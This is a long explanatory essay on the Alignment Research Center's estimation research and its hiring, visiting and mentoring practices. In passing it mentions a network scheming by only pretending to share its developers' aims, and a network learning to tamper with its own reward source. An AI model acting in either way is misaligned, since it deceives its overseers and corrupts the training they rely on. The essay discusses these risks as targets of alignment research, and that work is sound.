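All of this work is based on a conjecture that ARC calls the matching sampling principle. Neyman and colleagues treated it the same way as the algorithms, making proposals and looking for counterexamples.

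Their first version is that every kind of network has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling in the same time, if the estimator is given an explanation of the network's weights. The explanation can be at most about as long as the list of weights, and people don't need to be able to understand it.

This fails because the explanation could just be the answer. If the network's average output is 0.49, someone could write "0.49" as the explanation and the estimator could copy it.

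To fix this, the team gives the network a second input, called the context, and asks for the average output in a randomly chosen context. The explanation has to be the same for every context. If the context is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ different averages to estimate, far too many to write down. The estimator needs to be accurate only on average over contexts. Requiring accuracy in every context would be too strict, since a context could contain an arbitrary computer program that the explanation doesn't cover.

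The repaired version has another weakness, because an explanation might exist that no one can find. A stronger version therefore requires an algorithm that builds the explanation as the network trains, in about the same time as the training takes. If it took exactly as long, the developer would pay twice as much in total, which Neyman and colleagues call a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

Access to the training process matters because of a counterexample from cryptography. Winer explains on ARC's site that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network were scrambled this way, an estimator with only its finished weights could learn no more from them than from running the network. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording structure as training creates it.

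David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that this would produce the right explanations. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he argues that the method would have to reliably explain whether a network is scheming (only pretending to share its developers' aims), even though scheming doesn't affect how well the network does in training. It would also have to avoid wasting effort on countless other things that don't affect training performance. He couldn't see how to make it do both. Someone who had since returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the team now had much clearer and bolder answers to most of his questions, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

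### The compression proposal

Neyman and colleagues also suggested a way to prove the conjecture. The first step is to find an estimator that needs no explanation and works for any weights that can't be compressed, meaning that no much shorter program can quickly rebuild them. If the weights have structure that would mislead the estimator, the second step is to use that structure to compress them and run the estimator on the compressed version. They hoped any such structure would make the weights compressible.

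In May 2026 ARC wrote that it didn't think this worked quite as stated. Its counterexample is a network that begins by computing a one-way function (one that is easy to calculate but very hard to reverse) of its own weights.

Suppose someone tries random weights until the function's output begins with 20 zeros, which takes about a million attempts. The rest of the network uses this output, so the zeros may strongly affect the network's behaviour, but the weights still look random. A short program could find the weights again by repeating the search, but that is much too slow to count as quickly rebuilding them. Compressing the weights therefore doesn't capture this structure. ARC suggests that the function's output may be the thing to compress instead.

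In the same post, ARC still proposes looking for a more structured distribution from which the trained weights could be a typical random draw, and describes this as a kind of compression. It withdrew one exact statement but kept the idea behind it, as Christiano and colleagues often did with reporters in 2021. This time, the failed statement was precise enough to be refuted by a one-sentence counterexample.

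### What would refute the conjecture?

Refuting the matching sampling principle would require finding a kind of network for which no mechanistic estimator can match sampling, whatever explanation it is given. A single bad estimate isn't enough, because a defender can always reply that the explanation left something out. Ruling out every possible estimator is also hard without a definition of "mechanistic". If ARC dropped the word, the conjecture would be trivially true, since sampling matches itself.

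The breaker has a better chance of finding a counterexample among random networks without advice, because there is no explanation to blame for a failed estimate. ARC would particularly like an estimator for random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step and can in principle carry out any computation. It expects these to be much harder than MLPs.

The conjecture also has a broader form, in which a mechanistic estimate can match *any* method of estimation, given access to the training or selection process behind the network. Wu and colleagues call this bold. If it is true, someone could, for example, estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies, without having them play.

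ARC's confidence rests partly on an older idea, that a striking mathematical pattern always has a reason. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that prime numbers divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians later found a convincing heuristic argument for this, though it depends on an unproved hypothesis. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most well-studied patterns of this kind seem to have such an explanation. The best candidate they knew for an exception was that strong systems of axioms don't appear to contradict themselves. A pattern that nobody could explain after years of serious effort would count against the idea without disproving it.

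Winer admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand, in any non-trivial case, how to identify a network's structure and use it in an estimate. He thinks good toy examples would be "a huge win" and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

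## Whom ARC hires and how it tests applicants

In its notice for the early-2022 hiring round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) told people to apply above all if they felt excited about proposing algorithms and counterexamples like the ones in the ELK report. It thought creative people might fit especially well, such as someone who already had ideas for ELK, even ideas that didn't work. Experience designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalizing concepts would help, as would having thought a lot about alignment. ARC also hoped for broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, because its researchers often take test cases and counterexamples, such as the Game of Life and one-way functions, from those fields.

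In 2023 ARC said it now had a greater need for people with a strong theoretical background, for example in mathematics, physics or computer science. Its research had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and it was keen to hire people who could work on them, even without experience in alignment. It no longer mentioned algorithms and counterexamples among its criteria. In 2025 ARC opened a second hiring stream for people with some background in theory and some in empirical machine learning. On its 2026 hiring page, ARC doesn't mention separate streams and calls empirical machine learning a plus.

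ARC also recruits through MATS, where it published two different lists of requirements in 2026.

| Statement | What ARC asks for | Prior research record | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Excitement about proposing algorithms and counterexamples; creativity; experience with algorithms, proofs or formalizing; broad mathematics and computer science | Not needed | Two-hour remote interview; day on site; longer trial where practical |
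| 2023 | Strong theoretical background | Not needed, except to go straight into a permanent post | Three-hour take-home; 30-minute non-technical call; day on site |
| 2025 | Strong theory, or some theory and some empirical machine learning | As in 2023 | As in 2023 for theorists; machine-learning tests still in development |
| 2026 hiring page | Strong theory in most cases; machine learning a plus | No rule given, but a much higher bar for going straight into a permanent post | None listed |
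| MATS, summer 2026 | Mathematics at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university; ability to work without formal problem statements | None listed | MATS's application, then possibly interviews, work tests or writing samples |
| MATS, probably a later cohort | Mathematics, physics or computer science at the same level; good technical communication; interest in ARC's wider agenda | None listed | MATS's application, then further stages |

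Beginners can apply, but most of the people who would supervise them had already done research elsewhere when they joined ARC. This is true of at least five of the six mentors whose backgrounds MATS gives for ARC's stream. Hilton has a doctorate in set theory, and Victor Lecomte has one from Stanford, where he worked on computational complexity. Neyman and George Robinson, who has since left ARC, were doctoral students, Robinson in number theory. Wilson Wu had worked on other approaches to interpretability, and Winer's background is in statistical physics. Mentors are likely to be among ARC's more experienced people, so the typical recruit is probably less accomplished than this list suggests.

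When a reader of the 2023 notice asked how physics would be useful, someone at ARC replied that theoretical physicists seem to do a similar kind of mathematical problem solving. A few of ARC's topics, such as permanents, also come up in quantum field theory, but that wasn't a strong reason to prefer physicists. ARC often needs probability theory, computational complexity and discrete mathematics, but recruits only need to be able to learn them as the work requires.

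### Did ARC relax a requirement?

The two MATS lists differ on whether a fellow must be able to do research without a formal problem statement. In one, ARC calls this ability essential. In the other, MATS lists it as only preferred and suggests "coming up with counterexamples to existing algorithm proposals" as a possible project. That suggestion is the closest ARC has come since 2022 to advertising for breakers.

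The stricter list belongs to the summer cohort, which ran from June to August. MATS's *Summer 2026* page describes ARC's stream in the same words, including the remark that ARC might take a fellow based in London. ARC must have written this list before Christiano's return, because one version still gives Hilton as executive director. The looser list includes Christiano among the mentors, so it is probably newer. It could belong to the autumn cohort, which MATS says runs from 28 September to 4 December, or to the one MATS has announced for January 2027. But general text at the bottom of the same page refers to a "Winter 2026 cohort". If that label is right and only the mentors' names are new, ARC tightened the requirement instead of relaxing it.

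If the looser list is newer, ARC now also accepts physics or computer science in place of mathematics, and requires good technical communication and an interest in its wider agenda. It gives no reason for the changes, but one may be that work on estimating neural networks gives newcomers more exact problems than ELK did.

Even so, a fellow who dislikes vague problems might not reach ARC. Across its theory track, MATS looks for people willing to work on problems where finding the right formalization is part of the job. It cares less about their field than about evidence, ideally written, that they can do hard formal work.

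MATS also narrows the field before mentors choose. According to *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, an analysis of its selection process, about 2,200 people applied to its 10.0 cohort. MATS used language models to remove applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, suggest streams that might suit the others, and then grade the remaining applications against set criteria. Someone with good judgement but few credentials could do badly at these stages, though MATS doesn't require experience in AI safety.

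### What a three-hour puzzle can show

For the early-2022 round, candidates had a two-hour remote interview and then spent a day at ARC. By 2023, a take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles had replaced the interview. A reader of that year's hiring notice asked whether ARC wanted people at the level of the mathematical olympiads, the international contests for school students. ARC replied that most of the questions were easier than olympiad problems and that graduates with a relevant background should be able to manage them.

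A puzzle can test part of what a breaker does. In a made-up example, three events each have a probability of ½, and any two of them are independent. Must the probability of all three happening be ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛?

A good candidate would try small cases and find that the answer is no. Flip two fair coins, and let the events be:

- *A*: the first coin lands heads
- *B*: the second coin lands heads
- *C*: the two coins match

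Any two of these events happen together with probability ¼, as independence requires. But if both coins land heads they also match, so all three events happen together with probability ¼, twice the ⅛ that independence would give. The candidate has doubted a natural assumption, built the smallest case in which it fails, and checked that case by hand. The same construction with more coins produces the ten signals that low-order cumulant propagation fails on.

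The puzzle also leaves out much of the work of research. It states the claim to attack and has a definite answer, which applicants can find in minutes. At ARC, they would first have to notice that an algorithm relied on the assumption, then judge whether training could produce anything like the matching coins and whether the algorithm was worth repairing. A correct answer to the puzzle doesn't show how well they would do this.

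Time limits also distort the results by favoring people who work fast. Xu expects to spend a day or two mostly on one part of a problem, and someone who works well at that pace might do poorly in three hours.

ARC acknowledged most of this in its reply. It said it wanted research ability rather than skill at solving self-contained problems under time pressure, and that it also considered other evidence, such as a candidate's research record. It added that research ability is "unfortunately very hard" to assess. This makes the offer to people without a record harder to act on, because ARC can judge them only by the test, the call and the day on site. That may be why it prefers most recruits to come as visiting researchers first.

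ARC's notices don't describe what candidates do during the day on site. A day is long enough for a candidate to propose several algorithms, watch someone find counterexamples to them, and decide which to repair. If the visit includes this kind of work, ARC could learn much more from it than from the test.

### Open problems as bait

In 2023 ARC told potential applicants that the best way to find out whether they could contribute was to look at its recent problems. Some were purely mathematical, such as matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a table of numbers so that the whole table has a required property. Others were informal, such as how to find gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life. Much of the research fell in between, and ARC's example of this was the faults in cumulant propagation.

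The matrix problems are the easiest for a mathematician to start on and the least like the job. ARC warned that they were unusually difficult, self-contained and well-posed, which made them more suitable for prizes. Someone who enjoyed only these problems might be unhappy at ARC, where researchers often have to work out what the problem is. The faults in cumulant propagation are a better sample of the work, because an applicant has to decide what a good repair would look like as well as find one.

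One reader doubted that the problems would attract the right people. The reader had not studied *Formalizing the presumption of independence* closely, but took its main contribution to be a set of open problems and couldn't see why anyone should want to solve them. The paper mentioned possible uses in machine learning only briefly, in the last appendix, although the value of the work seemed to depend on them. The reader argued that being open doesn't make a problem interesting, because countless random mathematical statements are open too. Mathematicians care about a problem when solving it would need new insights, when a lot follows from the answer, or when someone has made a confusing idea precise. The reader saw little reason to drop their other work for ARC's problems, beyond trust in a vision that ARC had not yet explained.

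Someone at ARC called this a reasonable opinion. ARC had written a little about how heuristic arguments could help with ELK, but the writing was incomplete and not very clear. The team had concentrated on finding a good estimator because it saw this as the main technical risk. Now that it was hiring again, it needed to explain publicly why anyone should want such an estimator.

The reply also gave a use that doesn't depend on ELK. Suppose a developer has a reliable check for catastrophic behaviour, but the check is too slow to run on everything an AI system does. An estimator could calculate how likely the system is to fail the check on a given kind of input, even if failures are too rare to show up in testing. The developer would then:

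1. Search for a kind of input on which the estimated chance of catastrophe is especially high.
2. Adjust the system slightly to lower that chance.
3. Repeat until the search finds nothing worrying.

The person from ARC thought this use was much more straightforward than ELK, but had considered it in less detail.

Other readers were more easily persuaded. One pointed to ARC's blog posts, which explain the hopes for alignment in far more detail than the paper, though they don't make success look obvious. Another found the paper a welcome source of energy and optimism. The critic's complaint still seems fair as a comment on recruitment. People who already cared about ELK had a reason to try the problems, but ARC had just said it wanted mathematicians who might never have worked on alignment, and those mathematicians also needed a reason to try them.

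Christiano discussed the same difficulty later that year in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2023). He said that ARC had many open problems and perhaps should publish more of them, but held back because the team tended to think any particular one was probably hopeless. ARC had offered a prize for an open problem earlier in the year, and nobody had solved it.

He didn't think this showed the problems were beyond newcomers. The team had put in a combined total of about three years of full-time work, which is very little for a research problem. Someone with a new approach might still solve one in three to six months. He suggested that interested people read the 2022 paper and try to design an estimator that captures some set of informal arguments. If they failed, they would at least understand ARC's approach from a different direction.

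### Who suits the work?

Christiano told Patel that the most useful recruit would probably be interested in this particular project and care enough about alignment to keep going when the work got very hard. They should also be comfortable with a high chance of failure and with not knowing exactly what they were supposed to do. He put the chance of achieving everything ARC wanted at roughly 10–20%, and said the team had no beautiful results yet.

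He thought the project would be a terrible career move in most fields. Mathematicians mostly care about proofs, and physicists already use heuristic arguments without wanting to formalize them. If an adviser asked a doctoral student what they expected to prove in two years, the student would have to say there was a good chance of proving nothing.

He made an exception for theoretical computer science, where he thought the best work looked like this. His example was the interactive proof system, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker checker by answering its questions. Researchers began with an informal idea that seemed worth understanding, worked out a definition, built examples, and found out what was possible. A background in that kind of work is probably better preparation for ARC than a talent for solving problems that someone else has already stated. Such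 work also answers part of the critic's objection, since one reason the critic found a problem interesting was that it made a confusing idea precise.

Christiano said he might well have spent half his time on the problem for five years even if he hadn't cared about alignment, as long as he had a secure enough job. Few people starting out have one, so ARC needs recruits who either care about alignment or can take the risk.

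Two years earlier, while setting up ARC, Christiano used *AMA* (2021), an online question session, to describe the background he thought useful. He named learning theory, the mathematical study of how algorithms learn from data, as the most relevant part of theoretical computer science. He also recommended practice in designing and analysing algorithms, especially where the definitions are fuzzy or the problem starts out as an intuition. Cryptography, online algorithms (which must act before they have seen all their input) and algorithmic game theory seemed to him particularly good for this. Researchers in these fields often have to plan for an opponent or the worst possible input, which may be why the fields suit a breaker, though Christiano doesn't give that reason.

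He thought people would gain much more from doing research in these areas than from reading about them. He advised junior researchers to prove a few things, design a few algorithms, and get stuck on some problems until they found a way through. He also advised them to try to make one "unit of progress" alone, such as a new idea that helps with a core problem. As an undergraduate he had proved tiny theorems slightly beyond what was known, and he thought this was a good way to get access to mentors. He had also gained a surprising amount from final projects in graduate courses, where teachers could tell him which problems mattered.

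When asked about his main mistake as a researcher, Christiano said he regretted almost every time he had avoided a solution because it felt like cheating. The most important case was imitation learning, in which an AI system learns by copying what people do. He dismissed it between 2012 and 2014, and gave up on machine learning altogether. He only saw the mistake when he tried to write down more carefully why such methods were doomed. He said that solutions that feel like cheating often really don't count, but that he learned a lot by finding out exactly why. This fits well with ARC's interest in applicants who had ideas for ELK that didn't work, since someone unwilling to propose a bad algorithm would miss the counterexample that shows what is wrong with it.

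In the same session, Christiano said that the first people he hired would probably want to do the kind of theory he did. He hoped to hire about two researchers in 2021 and then double the group every year or two, and he said he would be surprised if he wanted to stop below ten. ARC still had only four permanent members in 2025. It paused hiring in January 2024 and again in April 2025, so its small size is only weak evidence that people with the skill are rare.

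ARC may eventually hire automation engineers, who would use AI to automate its research activities. Its 2026 hiring page tentatively invites expressions of interest but lists no qualifications, and ARC has no timetable for hiring. Testing an estimation algorithm against random samples would be a natural place to start, because a program can score the result. Choosing which toy case to study would be much harder to automate, because nobody has a way to score that choice in advance.

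## The visiting period and day-to-day supervision

People who pass ARC's tests usually start as visiting researchers. ARC now takes visitors all year, typically for ten weeks, though the length can be flexible. It prefers to start people this way so both sides can find out whether they suit each other.

ARC calls the visit a trial rather than training, but it doesn't mention any course beforehand, so a visitor who is new to this kind of research has to learn it during the trial. In ten weeks, or about fifty working days, a visitor who kept to Xu's usual pace of a day or two on each mode of work could switch between making proposals, simplifying them and looking for counterexamples 25 to 50 times. An adviser can then see whether the visitor's proposals improve from the first month to the second, which an interview can't show.

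Learners should propose plenty of algorithms that will probably fail, because they learn from the counterexamples. But during a trial, someone hoping for a permanent job may prefer to show their adviser only ideas they can defend. ARC doesn't discuss this problem in its hiring notices.

### How many visitors stay

In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expected to invite about half of its visitors to join full-time. In its 2025 posting, ARC expected to invite one third to one half. It gave no reason for the change, and both figures are expectations rather than counts of who stayed. The change may not mean much, because ARC has so few visitors. If it had six in a year, one invitation more or less would change the rate by 17 percentage points.

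The expected rates also seem high compared with ARC's growth. With three visitors at a time, each staying ten weeks, ARC could take about fifteen a year, and at those rates it would invite five to seven of them to stay. But ARC had three permanent members in 2023 and four in 2025. Some members left in that time, and ARC probably had far fewer than fifteen visitors a year because it paused hiring twice.

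Applicants have to plan for the possibility that ARC won't invite them to stay. In *Some ML projects and reflection*, Alek Westover wrote that his main plan was to try to work at ARC, the only place he knew of doing theoretical research that seemed likely to matter. He was optimistic, but also considered what he would do if ARC thought he was a bad fit, or if it decided heuristic arguments were impossible and shut down. He went on to work there.

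MATS fellows are in a similar position. They must be open to joining ARC full-time by September 2027, but ARC doesn't say how many it expects to keep.

### The working week

In 2023 the Alignment Research Center wrote that its researchers mostly worked independently and checked in with an adviser often, for example twice a week. The team broke large problems into manageable ones. It also spent a significant part of its time deciding what to work on, often at a weekly group meeting, and wanted new members to help with this. By 2025 the center had removed the mention of advisers from its posting and added that a typical researcher spent about a quarter of their time collaborating.

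According to MATS, each fellow meets their mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not uncommon. Fellows spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research. The mentor suggests projects, and they choose one together that suits both ARC's goals and the fellow's preferences. Most fellows work on several projects, and some have several mentors. Fellows can also work with anyone else at ARC, or with outsiders who have useful expertise.

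Over ten weeks of 40 hours, a fellow's time might divide like this, if the hours with the mentor don't count towards the quarter:

| Activity | Hours | Share of the stay |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the mentor | 10–30 | 2.5–7.5% |
| Collaborating or learning about others' research | About 100 | 25% |
| Everything else, mostly independent work | 270–290 | 67.5–72.5% |

So a fellow could spend three to ten times as long with other colleagues as with their mentor. If ARC passes on its judgement in person, much of that teaching must happen outside the official meetings.

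How often a visitor and adviser meet may matter as much as the total time they spend together. Xu starts to worry after about three days on a single step. An adviser who meets a visitor twice a week would notice they were stuck after about that long, while one who meets them once a week might not find out for five working days. ARC doesn't give this as its reason for meeting twice a week.

The week has probably changed since ARC wrote these descriptions. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that ARC's researchers now use AI extensively in their technical work. If AI does the long calculations, a visitor could test more proposals in ten weeks but would get less practice at the tedious calculations that Xu recommends working through.

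### What a visitor could learn from each meeting

ARC doesn't explain what newcomers should learn from these meetings, so most of this has to be inferred.

When a mentor and a fellow choose a project together, the fellow can learn which problems an experienced researcher considers small enough to finish and still worth solving. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) partly supports this. In it, a researcher with a background in statistical physics describes a two-week visit to ARC, which gave him small projects that fitted both its agenda and his training. But to learn how to choose projects, a visitor who is given one would also need to hear which others the mentor rejected and why.

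Visitors could learn at a check-in when to drop a proposal. Suppose a visitor working on covariance propagation suggests replacing its negative estimates of squares with zero, which breaks the rule about sums. The adviser must then decide whether to abandon the repair, relax the rule, or track more pairs. The visitor could have found the fault alone, but would learn more from hearing how the adviser decides.

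The group meeting is probably the best place to learn which counterexamples matter. Anyone can read on ARC's blog that the team gave up its exact claim about compressing a network's weights but kept the broader idea. If the team discussed this at a group meeting, a visitor could also have heard the arguments for giving up the whole idea.

Newcomers can also talk to people outside ARC, because ARC's office is in Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley. The physicist's hosts told him that it housed fifteen to twenty AI safety organisations, and he sat at different tables to meet people. People from other organisations could help a visitor judge whether ARC's problems are worth working on, although most would know less about the mathematics than ARC's researchers.

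### Accounts from people who worked there

The physicist compares ARC to a university computer science lab, where researchers have their own projects and meet regularly to work through obstacles. He found the problems "astonishingly concrete" and describes spending days at a whiteboard arguing with colleagues about combinatorics. His account supports ARC's own description of the work, but he visited for only two weeks, at the invitation of one of its researchers, and he doesn't recount any particular argument.

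Westover's *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of rough working notes on ARC's problems, comes closer to recording an actual exchange. He later added a warning that the notes contain major errors. They are more useful as evidence of how people at ARC responded to him than as mathematics.

He was working on 3SAT, a standard problem about variables that can each be true or false. Each condition requires at least one of three variables to have the value specified for it. ARC wants to estimate the share of possible settings that satisfy every condition. For example, suppose one condition requires at least one of *x*, *y* and *z* to be true, and another requires at least one of them to be false. Each condition rules out a different one of the eight possible settings, so the true share is 6/8, or 75%. Treating the conditions as independent gives (7/8)², or about 77%.

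Westover conjectured that, for any such problem, a mechanistic estimate could match sampling if someone supplied a good enough explanation. He then recorded what his colleagues thought of this and related ideas, using only their first names, which are presumably those of Lecomte, Winer and Neyman:

- Victor was "pretty sure" that the conjecture was false. Westover thought it might still be true in spirit.
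- Mike thought he might not have given enough power to the part of the setup that searches for explanations. Westover was unsure and kept his own version for the time being.
- Eric thought that even randomly generated problems might need an explanation if they came from a strange enough distribution. He gave an informal argument based on scrambled programs, which Westover didn't find very convincing. Westover wanted a proof, or at least a better informal argument.

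Xu and Christiano describe judgements of this kind. Before anyone had a full counterexample, the senior researchers said which claims they doubted, and at least one gave a rough reason. Westover didn't simply accept their views, but he recorded their verdicts in more detail than their reasoning, so his notes don't show whether he learned to make such judgements himself.

Under the heading "Breaking ARC", he also tried to attack the whole agenda. He posed a problem about estimating these shares without randomness, and thought that failing to solve it would be fatal for ARC. He then worked out that a solution would imply a result that, according to a friend, complexity theory can't yet prove. He concluded that nobody should expect to prove his conjecture either.

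This doesn't show that the conjecture is false, or that ARC couldn't find an algorithm that works in practice without a proof. A breaker has to notice this difference when deciding whether an objection matters. Westover doesn't say whether an adviser or anyone else pointed it out.

*David Matolcsi's Shortform* gives a much less happy account. Matolcsi worked at ARC for 15 months before he published his objections to its agenda. He thought readers would conclude that either the agenda was unsound or he still misunderstood some of its basics after more than a year. Either way, he wrote, his time there had not been productive. He felt intense shame when he imagined readers asking why he had stayed.

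His experience shows that a ten-week trial can miss a researcher's doubts about the purpose of the work. Someone may be good at the day's problems and still have such doubts, which may take much longer than ten weeks to resolve. The weekly discussions of priorities should help, but they didn't settle his doubts. He also seems to have been more useful to ARC than he suggests, since ARC names him among the researchers, visitors and collaborators whose work went into one of its posts. Disagreeing with the agenda did not make him unwelcome either, as ARC recommended his criticisms to its readers.

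### When Christiano left

In 2023 a newcomer could learn from Christiano, who had developed the method and led the team, or from Xu or Hilton, who worked closely with him.

On 16 April 2024, the US Commerce Secretary announced Christiano as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). The Department of Commerce tasked him with designing and running tests of the most advanced AI models. ARC had already paused hiring in January, but it didn't say whether the pause was related to his departure.

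The research continued without him in charge. Neyman (2025), in *ARC progress update*, wrote that ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since he first interned there in 2022. He attributed most of this to the new goal of outperforming sampling. Neyman works at ARC and so is not a neutral judge, but his account is some evidence that ARC could make substantial progress without its founder.

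ARC also credits Christiano with joint work in a post that appeared after Neyman's update and probably before Christiano's return, so the separation wasn't complete. Newcomers may still have had some contact with him, though he is not among the six mentors MATS named for the summer 2026 cohort (Hilton, Lecomte, Neyman, Robinson, Winer and Wu). Neyman, who went from intern to mentor, is the clearest example of someone learning at ARC and then supervising others there.

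The team changed again in 2026. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now lists Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Winer and Wu as its five full-time researchers. All five are also mentors in the MATS list that includes Christiano, so a fellow could get to know the whole research staff in ten weeks. Xu and Neyman are not on ARC's list, and Hilton is the only one who remains of the two permanent colleagues Christiano had in 2023. Winer was still a postdoctoral physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in late 2025, with an affiliation to ARC, so at least one of the current mentors joined full-time only recently.

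Christiano planned to make ARC's research his main focus for six months, while still advising the government one day a week. In 2026 he also joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. To free up time, he is hiring a chief of staff to manage hiring, funding, communication and everything else at ARC except the direction of the research.

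Five mentors could probably handle the meetings even if ARC grew quickly. With ten visitors shared equally, each mentor would spend two to six hours a week in meetings. Finding suitable problems for all ten could be harder, because each problem has to be small enough for a newcomer to make progress in a few weeks but still useful to the larger agenda.

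## Whether the skill can be taught and carries over to other work

If ARC takes on more visitors, it will have more reason to find out whether ten weeks with an adviser makes people better at the work. That depends on three claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others:

- People can learn to find good counterexamples.
- ARC's arrangement, with an adviser, small problems and frequent meetings, teaches them to do it.
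- Someone who does it well also does better research on other subjects.

Christiano comes closest to saying that people can learn the skill when he compares them with network theorists who keep making vague cases precise. ARC presents its visits as trials, so it is an inference that they teach the skill. Most attempts to apply the method to other work come from people outside ARC.

### Learned at ARC or brought along?

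ARC accepts physicists, number theorists and people who have never published research, so it must think either that they can learn to propose and break algorithms or that they already know how. Both are plausible. A complexity theorist may have spent years looking for inputs that defeat an algorithm, and most mathematicians test a conjecture on small cases before trying to prove it, so those who do well at ARC may have brought the skill with them. The stricter of ARC's two MATS listings also suggests that ARC expects applicants to arrive with some judgement.

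Xu begins *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* with an adapted dialogue in which a pupil, Mr Potter, asks where new algorithms come from. His teacher replies that people who read many books sometimes become able to write them, that nobody knows how, and that after all the advice "what remains is mystery". Xu then gives several pages of advice, so he presumably thinks people can learn part of the skill from a written account. But reading may not be enough, since Shah read Christiano's account, questioned him about it, and still didn't think he could use the method.

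Xu also limits his advice to one type of research. One reader asked how much of it applied outside "the kind of theory ARC does", and gave computational complexity as an example. That field is about as close to ARC's work as any, so advice that failed there would be very narrow. The passage Xu quotes from Tao suggests that the methods carry over better than the pace, since the mathematicians Tao describes also go back and forth between toy cases and counterexamples, but over years. Someone who learned at ARC to worry after three days on one step might give up too early on a good problem in complexity theory.

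### Demski's cooperative game

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, borrowed the two roles for "deconfusion", which means making a vague concept clear enough to reason with. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he suggests playing the game on the whole problem of avoiding an AI catastrophe. Words such as "agent", "optimization" and "values" will keep coming up in the arguments, and the players can't judge a plan properly until they define these words.

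Demski treats the game as cooperative, with the builder and breaker exploring the same set of plans and each guarding against a different kind of mistake. A helpful breaker looks for a counterexample that rules out many similar plans at once. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection, Demski takes that as a good sign, because the plan has become plausible enough to deserve more detail.

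He also drops the worst-case standard where it doesn't suit the question. A builder may argue that a plan will *probably* work, but must then state the assumptions that make each counterexample unlikely. The breaker can attack those assumptions, or point out that an unlikely counterexample has many relatives. For example, fifty independent ways to fail, each with a 1% chance, give a total chance of failure of

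1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%

Demski suggests measuring a plan's "safety margin" by how many of its assumptions could be false without ruining the case for it. Suppose a plan rests on three assumptions, and any two of them are enough to show that it is safe. Its margin is 1. If each assumption independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that at least two are true is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

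An argument that needed two particular assumptions would hold only 81% of the time. But if the three assumptions are always true or false together, both figures become 90%, and the spare assumption adds nothing. Demski warns that people can also overstate the margin by counting weak arguments.

His example of the right kind of result is the quantilizer, a design for an AI that doesn't always take the action with the highest score. It might instead pick at random from the top 1% of the actions a trusted source would suggest. No action is then more than 100 times as likely as it was for the trusted source, so the expected harm is at most 100 times as great. The quantilizer replaces a vague worry about "too much optimization" with a number that the designer can set.

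Demski asks his readers to play the game themselves and then try to define the terms their plans depend on. He reports no results from anyone who did. MATS linked to his post from job adverts in 2023 and 2024, so some newcomers to the field probably saw it, but that doesn't show whether it improved their research. He also says the exchange is, to an extent, "just the ordinary philosophical method" and a common pattern in other fields. If he is right, people can learn it in many places, and a former ARC researcher who uses it well elsewhere may not have learned it at ARC.

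### Can the game teach a bad habit?

In the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, objected that the game leads people to assume one speculative danger after another. He argued that they end up searching "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and can lose touch with the real problem.

In Turner's example, developers take a network trained by imitation and reward it for approaching a diamond. A breaker would worry that the network might learn to pursue the reward itself and tamper with whatever produces it. Turner guessed that the network wouldn't start with a detailed model of its own training, so the first rewards might strengthen its interest in diamonds and leave a reward-seeking motive little chance to develop. He accepted that his argument might be wrong, but complained that players tend to conclude that simple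 training obviously won't work. He would rather ask which training settings make it work.

Demski replied that the builder can make this argument in the game, and suggested that Turner had noticed a bias among players towards treating a counterexample as final and forgetting to return to the proposals they dropped. Turner agreed that he was criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, not its ideal form.

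His concession makes the objection more relevant to teaching, because a student could follow all the rules and still pick up the habit of dropping proposals too soon. Christiano guards against this by checking his failure stories for contradictions, but a beginner who has just found a counterexample to an expert's algorithm may not want to defend the algorithm.

### An exercise for beginners

In June 2023 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum adapted the two roles into an exercise for training big-picture intuitions about which solutions are promising. Its author knows of no other way to train them, and offers the exercise as a substitute for the feedback scientists usually get when reality proves them wrong.

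The participant first writes a plan for avoiding disaster, which can be a single paragraph. They then add detail to its weakest part and look for one or two flaws that would break the plan. They repeat the process if they can repair the plan, and start a new one if they can't.

The author's example is a plan to build an "oracle", an AI that makes predictions but takes no actions. Six months later, a competitor might build an AI that does act, and the plan does nothing to prevent this. In the repaired version, the developers ask the oracle how to persuade the competitor to stop. A plan can survive many rounds of objection and repair by growing more complicated, and the author advises scrapping it once it needs 37 separate steps to succeed.

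Participants are meant to leave out flaws they find far-fetched, even though ARC's worst-case standard would count them, so they practice a related skill, judging which failures are likely enough to matter. The exercise also depends on participants believing in their plans. Pessimists may start with a plan that has a 5–10% chance of working, but the author says elsewhere that people should aim for plans they give more than a 50% chance, leaving aside what other experts think. Learning only that a 5% plan fails gives participants about 0.07 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a 50% plan, though the reason for the failure may teach them more.

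The author ran an earlier version of the exercise as a workshop but doesn't report testing the participants before or afterwards. The exercise is meant to make participants much more pessimistic about their plan, but someone who talked themselves out of a good plan would also become more pessimistic. The author recommends showing plans to other people, which should catch some of these mistakes. Demski and a third researcher, John Wentworth, had already described similar exercises, so several people found the idea natural, but none of this shows that the exercise works.

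### From failure stories to experiments

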